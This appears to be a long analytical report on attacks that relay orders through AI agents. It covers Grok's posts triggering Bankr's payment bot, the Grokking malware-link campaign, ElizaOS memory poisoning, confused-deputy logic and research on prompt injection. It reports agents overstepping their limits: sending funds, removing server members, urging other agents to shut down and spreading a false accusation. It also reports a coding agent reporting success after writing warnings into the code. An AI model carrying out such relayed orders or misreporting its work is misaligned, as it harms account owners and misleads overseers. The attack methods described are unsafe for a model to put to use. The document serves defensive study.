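Across all seven coding attacks, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in README and TODO files 2.6 times as often as instructions in code or data files. Guo and colleagues describe this as agents trusting some parts of their environment more than others, but they note that they measured behaviour and did not observe trust inside the model. People write instructions for developers in README files, so it isn't surprising that a model would follow instructions there more often.

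The top row matters most for relay chains. Guo and colleagues included it only as a comparison, because an outsider normally can't edit the user's request. But an executing agent on a social platform treats a post that mentions it as the user's request. An attacker who gets a posting agent to write that post has therefore put text in one of the most effective locations in the experiment. This extrapolates from coding tasks to payments, and Guo and colleagues did not test a relay chain.

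An instruction's position within a document mattered less consistently. In the tool-use tasks, the older model GPT-4o followed 51.2% of instructions at the end of a text and 39.5% at the start. For GPT-5.4 in the coding tasks, the difference was less than half a percentage point. The evidence from office work is fairly thin. In 1,440 runs of one task, success ranged from 1.4% in Jira, a tool for tracking work, to 6.9% in the chat service Slack, and their margins of error overlap slightly.

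The choice of model often made a bigger difference than the location. Averaged over the locations in the coding tasks, the attacks succeeded 67% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.4% against Grok 4.6 and 0.6% against GPT-5.6. An operator could therefore greatly reduce the risk by changing models. But all these figures come from one fixed wording of the attack, and a determined attacker would try others. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write better attacks against GPT-4o, then used its attacks on GPT-5.4 in 30 new tool-use cases. These attacks succeeded in a third of the cases, while three standard attack templates failed every time.

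The study also shows that repeated attempts can succeed less often than the formula predicts. In one test, the attacker could try the same wording in several locations and needed only one success. Trying more locations could not raise the overall success rate above the share of cases in which at least one location worked. Most failures would also have given the operator no warning. When GPT-5.4 read a malicious instruction in the tool-use tasks and the attack failed, it ignored the text two-thirds of the time and openly rejected it one-third of the time.

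### Memory shared between platforms

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that can post on social platforms and trade cryptocurrency. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and set it up to post and answer replies. They then replied to it with an ordinary request for 0.001 ETH. The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network with real funds. Because the same agent talked to strangers and controlled the wallet, the attack didn't need a second agent.

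Patlan and colleagues then put tags around text from X and told the model to treat anything inside them as untrusted data. This stopped the simple request but failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and apps, and the earlier payment in that history seemed to make the stranger's request look normal.

The shared history also allowed an attack from one platform to another. On the chat service Discord, Patlan and colleagues sent the agent a message that contained a made-up record of past instructions between harmless questions. The agent answered only the last question, but ElizaOS stored the whole message. Later, a different user on X asked the agent to send some cryptocurrency on a test network, and the agent sent it to the attacker's address. Checking that user's identity would not have helped, because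 their request was legitimate.

Anyone who could talk to the agent on Discord could influence payments ordered on X, even without an X account. An operator who looked only at the conversation on X would not find the attacker.

These were demonstrations on a live system and did not measure how often such attacks work. To measure that, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks, and used it to test four models from 2024 and early 2025. Ordinary prompt injections almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model in the test. Additional training cut the success rate of false memories against a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only on single-step tasks.

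The 55.1% figure doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a false memory stored and retrieved, because the benchmark put each one directly into the text that the model received. Some of the gap between false memories and prompt injections may also be due to wording. The core instructions were the same, but the prompt injections were wrapped in a well-known attack phrase, while the memories had a neutral introduction.

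No independent group appears to have replicated the ElizaOS experiments. Four of the five original researchers wrote a follow-up on web agents, which *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) cites. Other groups have found related weaknesses in different systems. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports that a single interaction can plant a memory that steers an agent's later answers towards an output the attacker chose. Chu's survey cites an attack called MINJA, which needed only ordinary queries and got its false entries into memory 98.2% of the time. For such an attack to work, the agent must also retrieve the stored entry later and act on it.

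Giving each user a separate memory would have stopped the Discord message from reaching the user on X. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that an attacker could still get text into a separate memory by writing a web page, shared document or email that the agent saves text from. *Conartist* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, includes the output of scheduled jobs among the places where an agent may later read an attacker's text. A full list of effective writers therefore has to include everyone whose text the agent has saved, even people who have since deleted their posts or left the platform.

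## What a message gains by passing through an assistant

Under Bankr's rule, an account's posts can only move money from that account's wallet, so the request for the 3 billion DRB in Grok's wallet worked only because Grok's account posted it. Bankr's bot would have refused the same request from anyone else on X.

An assistant can change a message in three ways when it repeats it. It can turn obscure or encoded text into plain text, as Grok reportedly did with Morse code in May 2026. It can drop the record of who asked. It can also put its own name on the message, which then reaches the assistant's audience and is treated by the platform's filters as the assistant's post.

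Converting a message to plain text helps an attacker because software further along the chain may not be able to read the original, and a filter that looks for payment orders won't find one in Morse code. An assistant also turns unencoded content into plain text when it reports words in a picture, speech in a video or a link in an obscure field.

The platform usually keeps a record of who asked. On X, every reply includes the ID of the post it answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used those IDs to match 169,137 of Grok's replies from March to May 2025 with the posts that prompted them. But an executing agent that reads only the reply's text and author, like the bot in Privy's tutorial, never looks up the earlier post. The requester can also delete that post. The study had to leave out exchanges in which either post was no longer available.

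Grok's name probably makes a claim more convincing to some readers and less convincing to others. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found in a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States that fact-checks by chatbots shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines.

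The evidence on AI readers is also mixed. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it. But in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 44% for instructions hidden in an outside service's response. Coming from an agent therefore doesn't automatically make a message more effective. Both studies tested agents set up to work together, so their figures may not apply to a bot that reads strangers' posts.

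### The Grokking campaign

In September 2025, fraudsters exploited an assistant's replies without needing a second AI agent. Nati Tal, who heads a security company's research team, Guardio Labs, described the scheme in posts on X and called it Grokking. ForkLog reproduced one of the posts, dated 3 September.

X allows promoted posts to contain text, images or video, but not links, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections*. Fraudsters paid to promote videos that used adult content as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field below the video player, which X apparently did not scan. An account then replied to the advertisement, tagged Grok and asked where the video was from. Grok read the field and replied with the full link, which people could now click.

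Gonzales (2025) wrote in *Cybercriminals ‘Grok’ Their Way Past X’s Defenses to Spread Malware* that the attackers asked these questions themselves. Digitpatrox said only that this was likely. Either way, someone reading the thread would have seen what looked like a curious viewer getting an answer from X's own assistant.

The links led through advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests and software that steals personal information. Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts using the method within a few days, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. The accounts kept posting until X suspended them.

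Grok's reply moved the link from a place where few people would notice it to one that Tal called "impossible to miss". The reply also came from an account that Tal described as "system-trusted", meaning that X did not give its posts the usual scrutiny. This second advantage is less certain, because Tal also wrote that X did not scan for malicious links at all. If he meant that literally, any account could have posted the link under the advertisement, and Grok's reply mainly made the link look like a genuine answer.

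The size of the audience for Grok's replies is easy to overstate. Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links* quotes Tal's estimate that the promoted posts received 100,000 to more than 5 million impressions. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, and the estimate is for the advertisements. None of the reports gives the number of people who saw Grok's replies, clicked the links or lost anything.

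Grok's replies usually reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, collected a few months before the campaign, the median reply had 44 impressions and no likes. The fraudsters bought an audience by promoting the video, and Grok then showed that audience a link. At the top of Tal's range, one click per 10,000 impressions would have meant about 500 clicks from a single advertisement.

Tal said that Grok's repetition of a link also improved the linked site's search ranking and reputation. That would help the fraudsters even if nobody clicked the link, but the reports don't measure the effect.

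This chain ended with a person's click, so an assistant can make a message more dangerous even when the reader is human and has time to be suspicious. A bot that moves money is an easier target in one respect. It needs to read the message only once, so the attacker doesn't have to buy an audience.

The campaign didn't need prompt injection either. Somebody asked Grok an ordinary question and Grok answered it correctly, so training Grok to ignore hidden instructions would not have stopped it. In SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025), Andrew Bolster of the security firm Black Duck linked the scheme to the "lethal trifecta", meaning systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Grokking required only untrusted content and a way to publish it, since the link was already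 in a public post.

### What X changed afterwards

X does not appear to have announced a fix. Tal reported the problem to the company, but Digitpatrox wrote that he had received only unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had his report. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* said fixes were under way but did not describe them. It recommended that X scan all metadata fields and that Grok filter links before repeating them.

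X's only visible response was to suspend the accounts, after hundreds of them had kept posting for days. X may also have changed the "From:" field or Grok's replies without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it made neither change.

Landymore did not connect Grok's March 2026 paywall to Grokking. The paywall would be a modest obstacle to Grokking, since people who already pay to promote their posts can probably afford a subscription.

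Scanning the "From:" field would have been a better fix than teaching Grok to be suspicious of questions about videos, because X could then have rejected the advertisement before Grok or anyone else read the link.

### An agent that refused

Assistants can refuse to pass a message on. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging accounts. They had their own email accounts, talked to people and each other on Discord, and could run commands on virtual machines.

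In case study 12, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to publish an announcement on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The announcement was disguised as an urgent system update and contained an encoded passage. Any agent that decoded and obeyed the passage would email its identifiers to a third party and post a false warning about an imminent data wipe.

The agent decoded the passage, described it as an attempt to steal data and amplify harm, and refused to publish it. The researcher claimed to have permission to test its security, but the agent still refused. Case study 12 also covers three other kinds of attempt, all unsuccessful:

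| Attempt | What the researcher wanted | Does it test relaying? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded passage in a fake system update | Publication to other agents | Yes |
| Instructions written in an image | The same data theft and false warning | Partly |
| Fake commands that claimed to turn off safety settings | Instructions for starting a car without its key | No |
| Fake authority tags combined with role-play | Restricted technical information | No |

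The agent refused more than 14 variations of the attempt with fake authority tags. It consistently refused to give out restricted information, but this is little evidence of how often it would pass on a malicious message. Shapira and colleagues describe one example each of the encoded announcement and the image.

An agent that refuses twice may still have a fairly high failure rate. If it relayed 30% of such messages and each attempt were independent, it would refuse two in a row 49% of the time. Shapira and colleagues call their experiments simple case studies and warn that a failed attack doesn't mean the attack is impossible. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them found a way.

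Two other cases in the same study ended differently. In case study 10, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for its Discord server, in a document the researcher could edit later. The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the document to another agent without being asked.

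In case study 11, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and reported that a fictional man was planning to hurt people. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list. It also tried to post about the man on Moltbook, and failed only because of an unrelated suspension.

The wording of the messages may explain part of the difference. The announcement in case study 12 contained explicit instructions to steal data and spread a false story, so an agent that decoded it could see its purpose. The constitution looked like a set of community rules, and the accusation looked like an emergency warning from the owner. A request to send tokens to an address is more like these two, because its wording doesn't show that it is a theft.

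### Why refusal is hard to get right

Most requests that an attacker could use are ordinary. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort requests to Grok by purpose. They classed 36.6% as requests for information, such as who is in a picture or what a film is about. The fraudsters' question about the source of a video would fit easily in this group. They classed another 4.4% as requests to explain, summarise or translate something.

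If 4.4% of the 7.1 million posts that called on Grok in the last week of August 2025 asked for an explanation, summary or translation, that small share came to about 312,000 requests. A rule that wrongly refused 1% of them would have turned down about 3,100 requests that week. These figures are rough because the calculation combines two samples from different months.

The harm also depends on whether other bots act on the post. If none acted on Grok's posts, decoding a payment order would move no money. If somebody has connected a wallet to Grok's account, the same reply triggers a transfer, and Grok may have no information about that connection. A developer could also launch an agent tomorrow that acts on posts Grok's makers consider harmless today. In case study 12, by contrast, the researcher openly asked the agent to address other agents, so the request itself identified the audience.

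Shapira and colleagues found that agents often lost track of their audience even in a small group. In one case, an agent named Ash said it would reply only by email, then posted related content in a public Discord channel. The researchers argue that current agents lack a reliable model of who can see their messages and who might be affected by their actions. Keeping track of every program that reads a public post on X would be much harder.

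An operator's instructions can make an assistant less likely to refuse. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, a statement from its account, reproduced by Willison (2025), blamed an instruction to follow the tone and context of the user's post, which had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. Developers add such instructions to make an assistant pleasant to talk to, and may not think of them as security settings.

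A blanket refusal to repeat other people's messages would also prevent useful exchanges. In case study 16 of *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them. Mira had already complied, but said it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future. The two agents shared information about a person much as Ash did in case study 11, but Doug's warning was based on fact.

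An assistant could paraphrase an encoded message instead of refusing to translate it or repeating the order it contains. For example, it could say that the message asks a payment bot to send tokens. The user would still learn what the message means, and an executing agent would be less likely to find a command in the reply. But this would work only if the assistant recognised the order, and a user who wanted an exact translation could reasonably object to a paraphrase.

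### Screening outgoing posts

Developers can use separate software, rather than the assistant itself, to check each reply before it appears and hold back anything that looks like a command to a known bot. CryptoSlate proposed this after the May 2026 transfer, along with a check on any text that Grok has decoded. The checks would have to be automatic because the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample took 2.68 minutes, and *Fact-check?* (2026) says that Grok typically answers within seconds.

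GitHub, a platform where developers store and work on code, already vets what its agents write. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists this among the security principles of its Agentic Workflows, which let AI agents help run software projects. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes the procedure. The agent has permission only to read. To post a comment, it submits a structured request to a separate program, which checks the format, enforces a limit on the number of posts and cleans the text before publishing the comment.

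A project can also give this program a list of approved web domains, and the program will remove links to any others. The list is empty by default, which means no links are filtered. Another setting, on by default, adds a footer that links to the workflow run and to the issue or discussion that triggered it, if there is one. Readers can therefore trace a comment to the request behind it, which they can't do from the text of a reply by Grok.

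Screening what an assistant is about to post has an advantage over screening what it reads. If an attacker hides an order in code and the assistant decodes it, the order is in plain English by the time the outgoing check runs. The check also doesn't have to determine anyone's intent. Suppose a user asks Grok how Bankr works, and Grok's answer includes a sample command that tags the bot. The user means no harm, but the bot might act on the sample, so the check should hold back the answer or remove the tag.

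A simple version would remove tags for automated accounts from Grok's replies. X already requires those accounts to carry a label, so xAI could in principle use X's records instead of compiling its own list. According to published reports of the May 2026 transfer, Grok's reply tagged Bankr's bot, so removing the tag might well have prevented the transfer. Users would lose little, since they could still tag the bot themselves.

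But some executing agents don't wait for a tag, as in Manifold's sales threads. To catch orders there, the check would have to recognise an order from its wording and detect that a bot was following the thread. Payment bots accept casual English, so there is no fixed list of phrases to block. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game", in which attackers rephrase or split up their messages and stricter filters block more legitimate text. GitHub Next was writing about text that agents read, but the same difficulty applies to text they publish.

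Links need a different check because a filter for bot commands would have let every Grokking reply through. Each reply contained only an answer and a web address. A list of approved domains works for a software project that links to a few known sites, but it would remove many useful sources from an assistant that answers questions about the whole web. X could use a narrower rule for Grok, extending its ban on links in promoted posts to Grok's replies under those posts. Users would occasionally lose a legitimate link to an advertiser's site.

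xAI would also have to pay for the checks and handle complaints about withheld replies, while much of the benefit would go to the customers of other companies' bots. Screening is still worth doing because it can stop the obvious cases cheaply. But an executing agent's developer can't rely on it, because they don't control whether the assistant's operator keeps the filter running, and the operator may never have heard of their bot.

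A platform can avoid judging the text. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that posts by GitHub's own automation account do not trigger other workflows, whatever they contain. GitHub introduced the rule to prevent endless loops, but it would also keep one agent from taking another's comment as a command. GitHub can enforce the rule because it runs both the account that posts and the system that reacts. On X, many companies own the programs that react, so X would have to withhold Grok's posts from those programs or persuade each company to ignore Grok's account.

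## Why the executing agent obeys: identity taken for authority

Bankr's bot correctly identified who posted the payment request in May 2026, but it should not have sent the tokens, because the person who wanted the transfer had no right to them. For decades, computer security has treated identifying who sent an order as separate from deciding whether to carry it out.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

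In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about how people used the programming language to a file called STAT in the system directory SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

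The directory also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing records. A customer who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write to the directory, the operating system allowed it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence. After that, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it had no way to state which authority it was using for a particular file.

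The parts of the story match the May 2026 transfer closely:

| At Tymshare | In the relay chain |
|---|---|
| A customer with no right to change the billing file | An attacker with no right to Grok's tokens |
| The compiler | Grok |
| The file name that the customer supplied | The payment request that the attacker got Grok to post |
| The licence to write in SYSX | Bankr's rule that an account's posts can spend from its wallet |
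| The operating system, which checked the compiler's licence | Bankr's bot, which checked whose account had posted |
| The billing file | 3 billion DRB |

Grok's habit of decoding puzzles corresponds to the compiler's debugging code. The habit moved no money until Bankr connected a wallet to Grok's account. Unlike Tymshare, which gave the licence to its own compiler, Bankr gave this power to another company's system, and xAI had apparently never asked for it.

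One could also reasonably call Bankr's bot the deputy, since it made the transfer. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. Neither bot clearly meets all four, because the attacker sent a request only to Grok and only Bankr's bot made a transfer. The definition fits best if the two bots count as one deputy, which is awkward because a different company controls each one.

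A single agent met the conditions in one experiment by Shapira and colleagues. After persuading the agent, Ash, to follow an editable constitution, a researcher added a table of "banned members" to it and asked Ash to enforce the bans. Ash, which had the powers of the Discord server's owner, removed the people on the list, including some of the research team, even though the researcher was not Ash's owner.

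### Permission that comes with the request

Tymshare could have made the compiler check file names, but Hardy saw problems with every version of this. Refusing all names in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only BILL would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

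Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would be unable to give it a capability for them. Similarly, an attacker would have had to supply permission to spend from Grok's wallet along with the request. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that hand tasks to each other. An agent can pass on all or part of its permission, but the next agent can never end up with more.

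Capabilities are hard to use in public posts, because every reader could copy one that worked for whoever held it. The capability would have to be sent privately or be valid for only one specific order.

### A logic of who said what

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) separates two questions a computer must answer before it grants a request: "Who said this?" (authentication) and "Who is trusted to access this?" (authorisation). It also develops a logic for answering them. The logic's basic unit is the principal, which is any possible source of a request, such as a person, a machine or a communication channel. Three of the logic's expressions are enough to analyse a relay chain.

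- **A says s** means that principal A makes the statement s. Orders count as statements too, so "read this file" becomes "it would be a good thing to read this file".
- **A speaks for B**, written A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says s, we can conclude that B says s. For example, a computer terminal speaks for the person using it.
- **A quoting B says s**, written (A | B) says s, means that A says that B says s. It doesn't follow that B said it, since A "could be mistaken or lying".

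A person's words always reach a program through a channel, and the program has to work out whom that channel speaks for. Lampson and colleagues noted that a request may pass through several machines that are not equally trustworthy. A server might then need to identify the source of a request as "Abadi working through a remote machine", not simply "Abadi".

### Where the bot's reasoning goes wrong

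Let G be Grok's account, U the unknown user who prompted it, and s the order to send the tokens. C is the channel, which here means the posts that X labels with G's account ID. A bot that acts on any order from the right account reasons as follows:

1. C says s, because a post from C contains s.
2. C ⇒ G, because X shows only G's posts under that ID.
3. Therefore G says s.
4. G may spend from the wallet, under Bankr's rule.
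5. Therefore the bot carries out s.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 from steps 3 and 4. The mistake is in step 1, which treats the words in the post as an order by G. Grok was answering a user, and the order in its answer came from that user. The accurate version of step 1 is

C says (U says s).

Since C speaks for G, this gives

G says (U says s), or (G | U) says s.

Bankr's rule gives permission to G. Nobody gave any to G quoting a stranger, so the bot should refuse.

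The transfer would go through under the extra assumption that (G | U) ⇒ G, meaning that Grok endorses every order it quotes. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, a principal can let another speak for it through a handoff, so G could make this assumption true by announcing it. There is no sign that xAI made such an announcement. The bot also shouldn't accept one in a post, because a stranger who can get Grok to post a payment order could probably get it to post a handoff too.

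The bot could instead assume that Grok quotes people accurately, so that (G | U) ⇒ U. It could then conclude that U says s and check what U is allowed to do. U isn't allowed to spend Grok's tokens, so the theft still fails, but many ordinary requests would work better. In the choir example, Namedesk would conclude that the choir's founder had asked for the web address and bill her instead of Wren.

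Most of Bankr's customers write their own posts and use the bot because it takes payment orders there, so excluding payments from Bankr's rule in step 4 would suit Grok but defeat the bot's purpose for nearly everyone else. Some would put the mistake in that step because the rule covers too much. Lampson and colleagues allow a limited form of "speaks for" that applies only to certain statements, so an account's posts could speak for its owner about everything except payments.

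Checking the requester's permissions, a common remedy for confused deputies, wouldn't prevent the theft in the Grok case. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent can open the personnel database and the employee can't, so the agent should check the employee's permissions before using its own. In the Grok case, the user that Bankr's bot can identify is Grok's account, which has permission, so the theft would pass the check even though the person who prompted Grok lacks permission.

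*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem inside a company. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify which program is calling but not whether the call was caused by an email.

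### Telling a quotation from a decision

The corrected derivation requires the bot to know that Grok was quoting someone. By published accounts, Grok's reply in May 2026 was a plain English instruction. A program reading only the text would have had no good way to tell it from an order that Grok's operator wanted. Asking a language model to judge from the wording would be unreliable, because an attacker can influence the wording.

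A post's position in a conversation is better evidence. Grok posted the order as a reply in both thefts, so Bankr's bot could treat every reply by an AI assistant as a quotation of the person it answers. This rule would catch the known cases, but it would sometimes attribute an order to the wrong person, since the order might come from a web page or an old memory. It would also wrongly refuse an assistant that had good reason to order a payment in a reply.

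A more exact test is whether the assistant would have posted the order if nobody else had asked for it. If not, the order is someone else's, even if the assistant rephrased it. But Bankr's bot can't apply this test, because it can't rerun Grok without the user's post.

Account owners could avoid the problem by giving orders through a separate channel that the assistant can't post to, such as an app that requires a login. The bot would then treat everything the assistant posts as conversation. The owner would lose the convenience of giving orders in posts, but an owner who has handed the account to an assistant may not miss it. Another option is to attach a record of where the text came from as it moves along the chain.

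*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that cryptographic evidence connect every agent's authority to a grant by a human. Nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so there was probably no such grant. A bot that followed this requirement would have refused all orders from Grok's account, without having to decide which were quotations.

### Agents that are meant to decide

Some operators want an agent to spend money on its own judgement. Suppose an investor gives a trading agent, T, a wallet and permission to trade. T reads posts about various tokens, decides to buy one, and posts an order to an executing agent. Here the executing agent is right to read the order as "T says s", and T has the permission it needs. Even if a false rumour led T to buy, the executing agent made no error about authority. A bank is in much the same position when it follows the instructions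 of a treasurer who has been lied to.

The weak point is then T's judgement, which the logic of quotation can't improve. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a malicious adviser misled six leading models in three simulated environments. When asked, the models could assess the adviser's intentions fairly accurately, but they still followed the advice. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will ignore someone it can tell is untrustworthy.

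The test of whether the agent would have acted without the stranger also becomes too strict. T wouldn't have bought the token without reading other people's posts, so the test would count every trade based on news as a quotation. Asking where the details of the order came from would be more useful. The decision is T's if T chose the token and the amount to suit the investor's goals, but T is mostly passing on an order if a stranger supplied the amount and the address. Some cases will fall in between, such as when a stranger persuades T to donate to a charity and also provides its address.

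An owner can keep part of the decision. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, A and B jointly say s only if each of them says it, so a wallet could require both T and the investor to approve an order. This protects the investor from T's mistakes, but the investor then has to approve trades.

Grok was not a trading agent like T, and nothing suggests that xAI had ever given it the job of managing a wallet.

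### Do models defer to other agents?

A bot like the one in Privy's tutorial can make this mistake without trusting Grok, because its language model only extracts the order. A model that was more suspicious of other agents would not help unless the developer also asked it to judge requests. Experiments on deference are still useful because they indicate whether a model could catch unauthorized requests when the permission rules are wrong.

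In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to install malware on a test machine. The command came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document the agent looked up, or from another agent that had read such a document. Each model faced six versions of the attack, up to three times each, and was counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once.

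The share of vulnerable models makes the effect of a peer agent look larger than it was. The last column below counts every combination of model and attack version in the detailed results.

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

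The increase from 74% to 81% came from six of the 18 models, which ran more versions of the attack for a peer agent than for a user. Five ran fewer, and seven ran the same number. The largest changes were in models that had mostly refused the user. Claude 4 Sonnet went from one version to four, and Llama 4 from none to four.

Even these changes may not be due to trust in other agents. The user's messages contained odd spelling, urgent capital letters and orders to ignore prior knowledge, which could make a model more likely to refuse. The peer agent passed on only the bare command. The receiving agent's standing instructions also stated that other agents would call on it for specific operations. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the result to trust between agents, but they didn't test the same bare command from a user, so the absence of those suspicious features could explain much of the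 result.

Three of the models were also tested with a tool that could only check a network connection. Malware from a user or document could still get through if it was added to the address the tool was meant to check. Malware from a peer agent couldn't, because the receiving model extracted the address and dropped the rest. A narrow tool gives less protection when its normal function is what the attacker wants, such as sending payments.

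Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three popular frameworks for linking agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious web page led an agent to a file that displayed a false error message saying the system had to run the file to read it. The agent reported the error to a coordinating agent, which had the file run. According to Triedman and colleagues, the adversary's requests then "appear as trusted outputs of trusted agents".

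The attack's reported average success rate across GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models was 45% to 64%, depending on the setup. (A simple average of the rates listed for each model is higher, at 49% to 77%.) Standard prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user openly asked for it, but the web attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with that model. Here too the wording differed, since the user asked for something plainly harmful and the error message looked like a routine technical problem.

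Warnings could also get lost between agents. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the coordinating agent, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

### Evidence from newer models

A clean test would send a current model the same order twice, once from a person and once from another agent. The 2026 experiments only approximate this. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacks passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks typed in directly, but the two sets of attacks used different techniques.

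Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the quotation error in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They built a system of three agents running GPT-5.2 and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Each agent had a defence called CaMeL, which gives the model that plans the work the user's instruction but not the untrusted data. The coordinating agent retrieved the data safely, then included a summary of it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the data to the outside address as well.

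Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In the 1992 logic, "the coordinator quoting the database says s" became "the coordinator says s". They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what agents can do on request, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that a whole system is safe if it reads untrusted data. The practical risk was small in their benchmark, where attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, compared with 12.9% without it, averaged over five models that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

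Newer models still have trouble with requests from people who have a legitimate role but no authority over the task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks, then added a message in which someone other than the user asked for a change, such as a different recipient for a payment. The models failed 42.2% of the tasks they had previously passed. That share was 55% in the strongest group of models and reached 73.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These senders were people, and the figures include every kind of failure, so they don't directly measure obedience to agents. They suggest that more capable models won't necessarily be better at checking authority.

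Agents also do each other favours. In the coding experiments of *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), GPT-6-Luna carried out the favour in 56% of cases, bypassing the intended workflow, and openly refused in 7.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash carried it out in 46.5% and refused in 2%. In most of the remaining cases, the agents took no action. These results are evidence that agents are obliging, but without a comparison with human requesters, they don't show that agents prefer other agents to people.

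Agents don't always obey, though the evidence for this comes from very small samples. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed, and when one agent revealed it, the other two didn't repeat it. In a separate system with a coordinating agent, sending a prompt once failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five.

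The sender's role seems to matter in at least two ways. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a lower-status role complied with more unsafe requests than agents in a higher-status role. In the case studies in *ClawSafety* (2026), however, agents trusted a colleague who worked on the same operations more than a superior. The paper attributes this to agents considering how plausible it is for that sender to make that request.

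An agent that judges orders by how plausible they look is poorly protected against theft by relay. An order to spend from Grok's wallet looks most plausible when it comes from Grok's own account. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), agents treated a planted "partner directive" in a law firm's files like a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most of the openly harmful instructions in those tasks, but it resisted much less often when the instructions looked like an ordinary step in the work.

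## Longer chains, loops and instructions that copy themselves

In the Grok transfers, text moved in one direction, from Grok to Bankr's bot. If the second agent's post also triggers the first agent, the chain becomes a loop, and it can keep running without an attacker.

### Aether and Clanker

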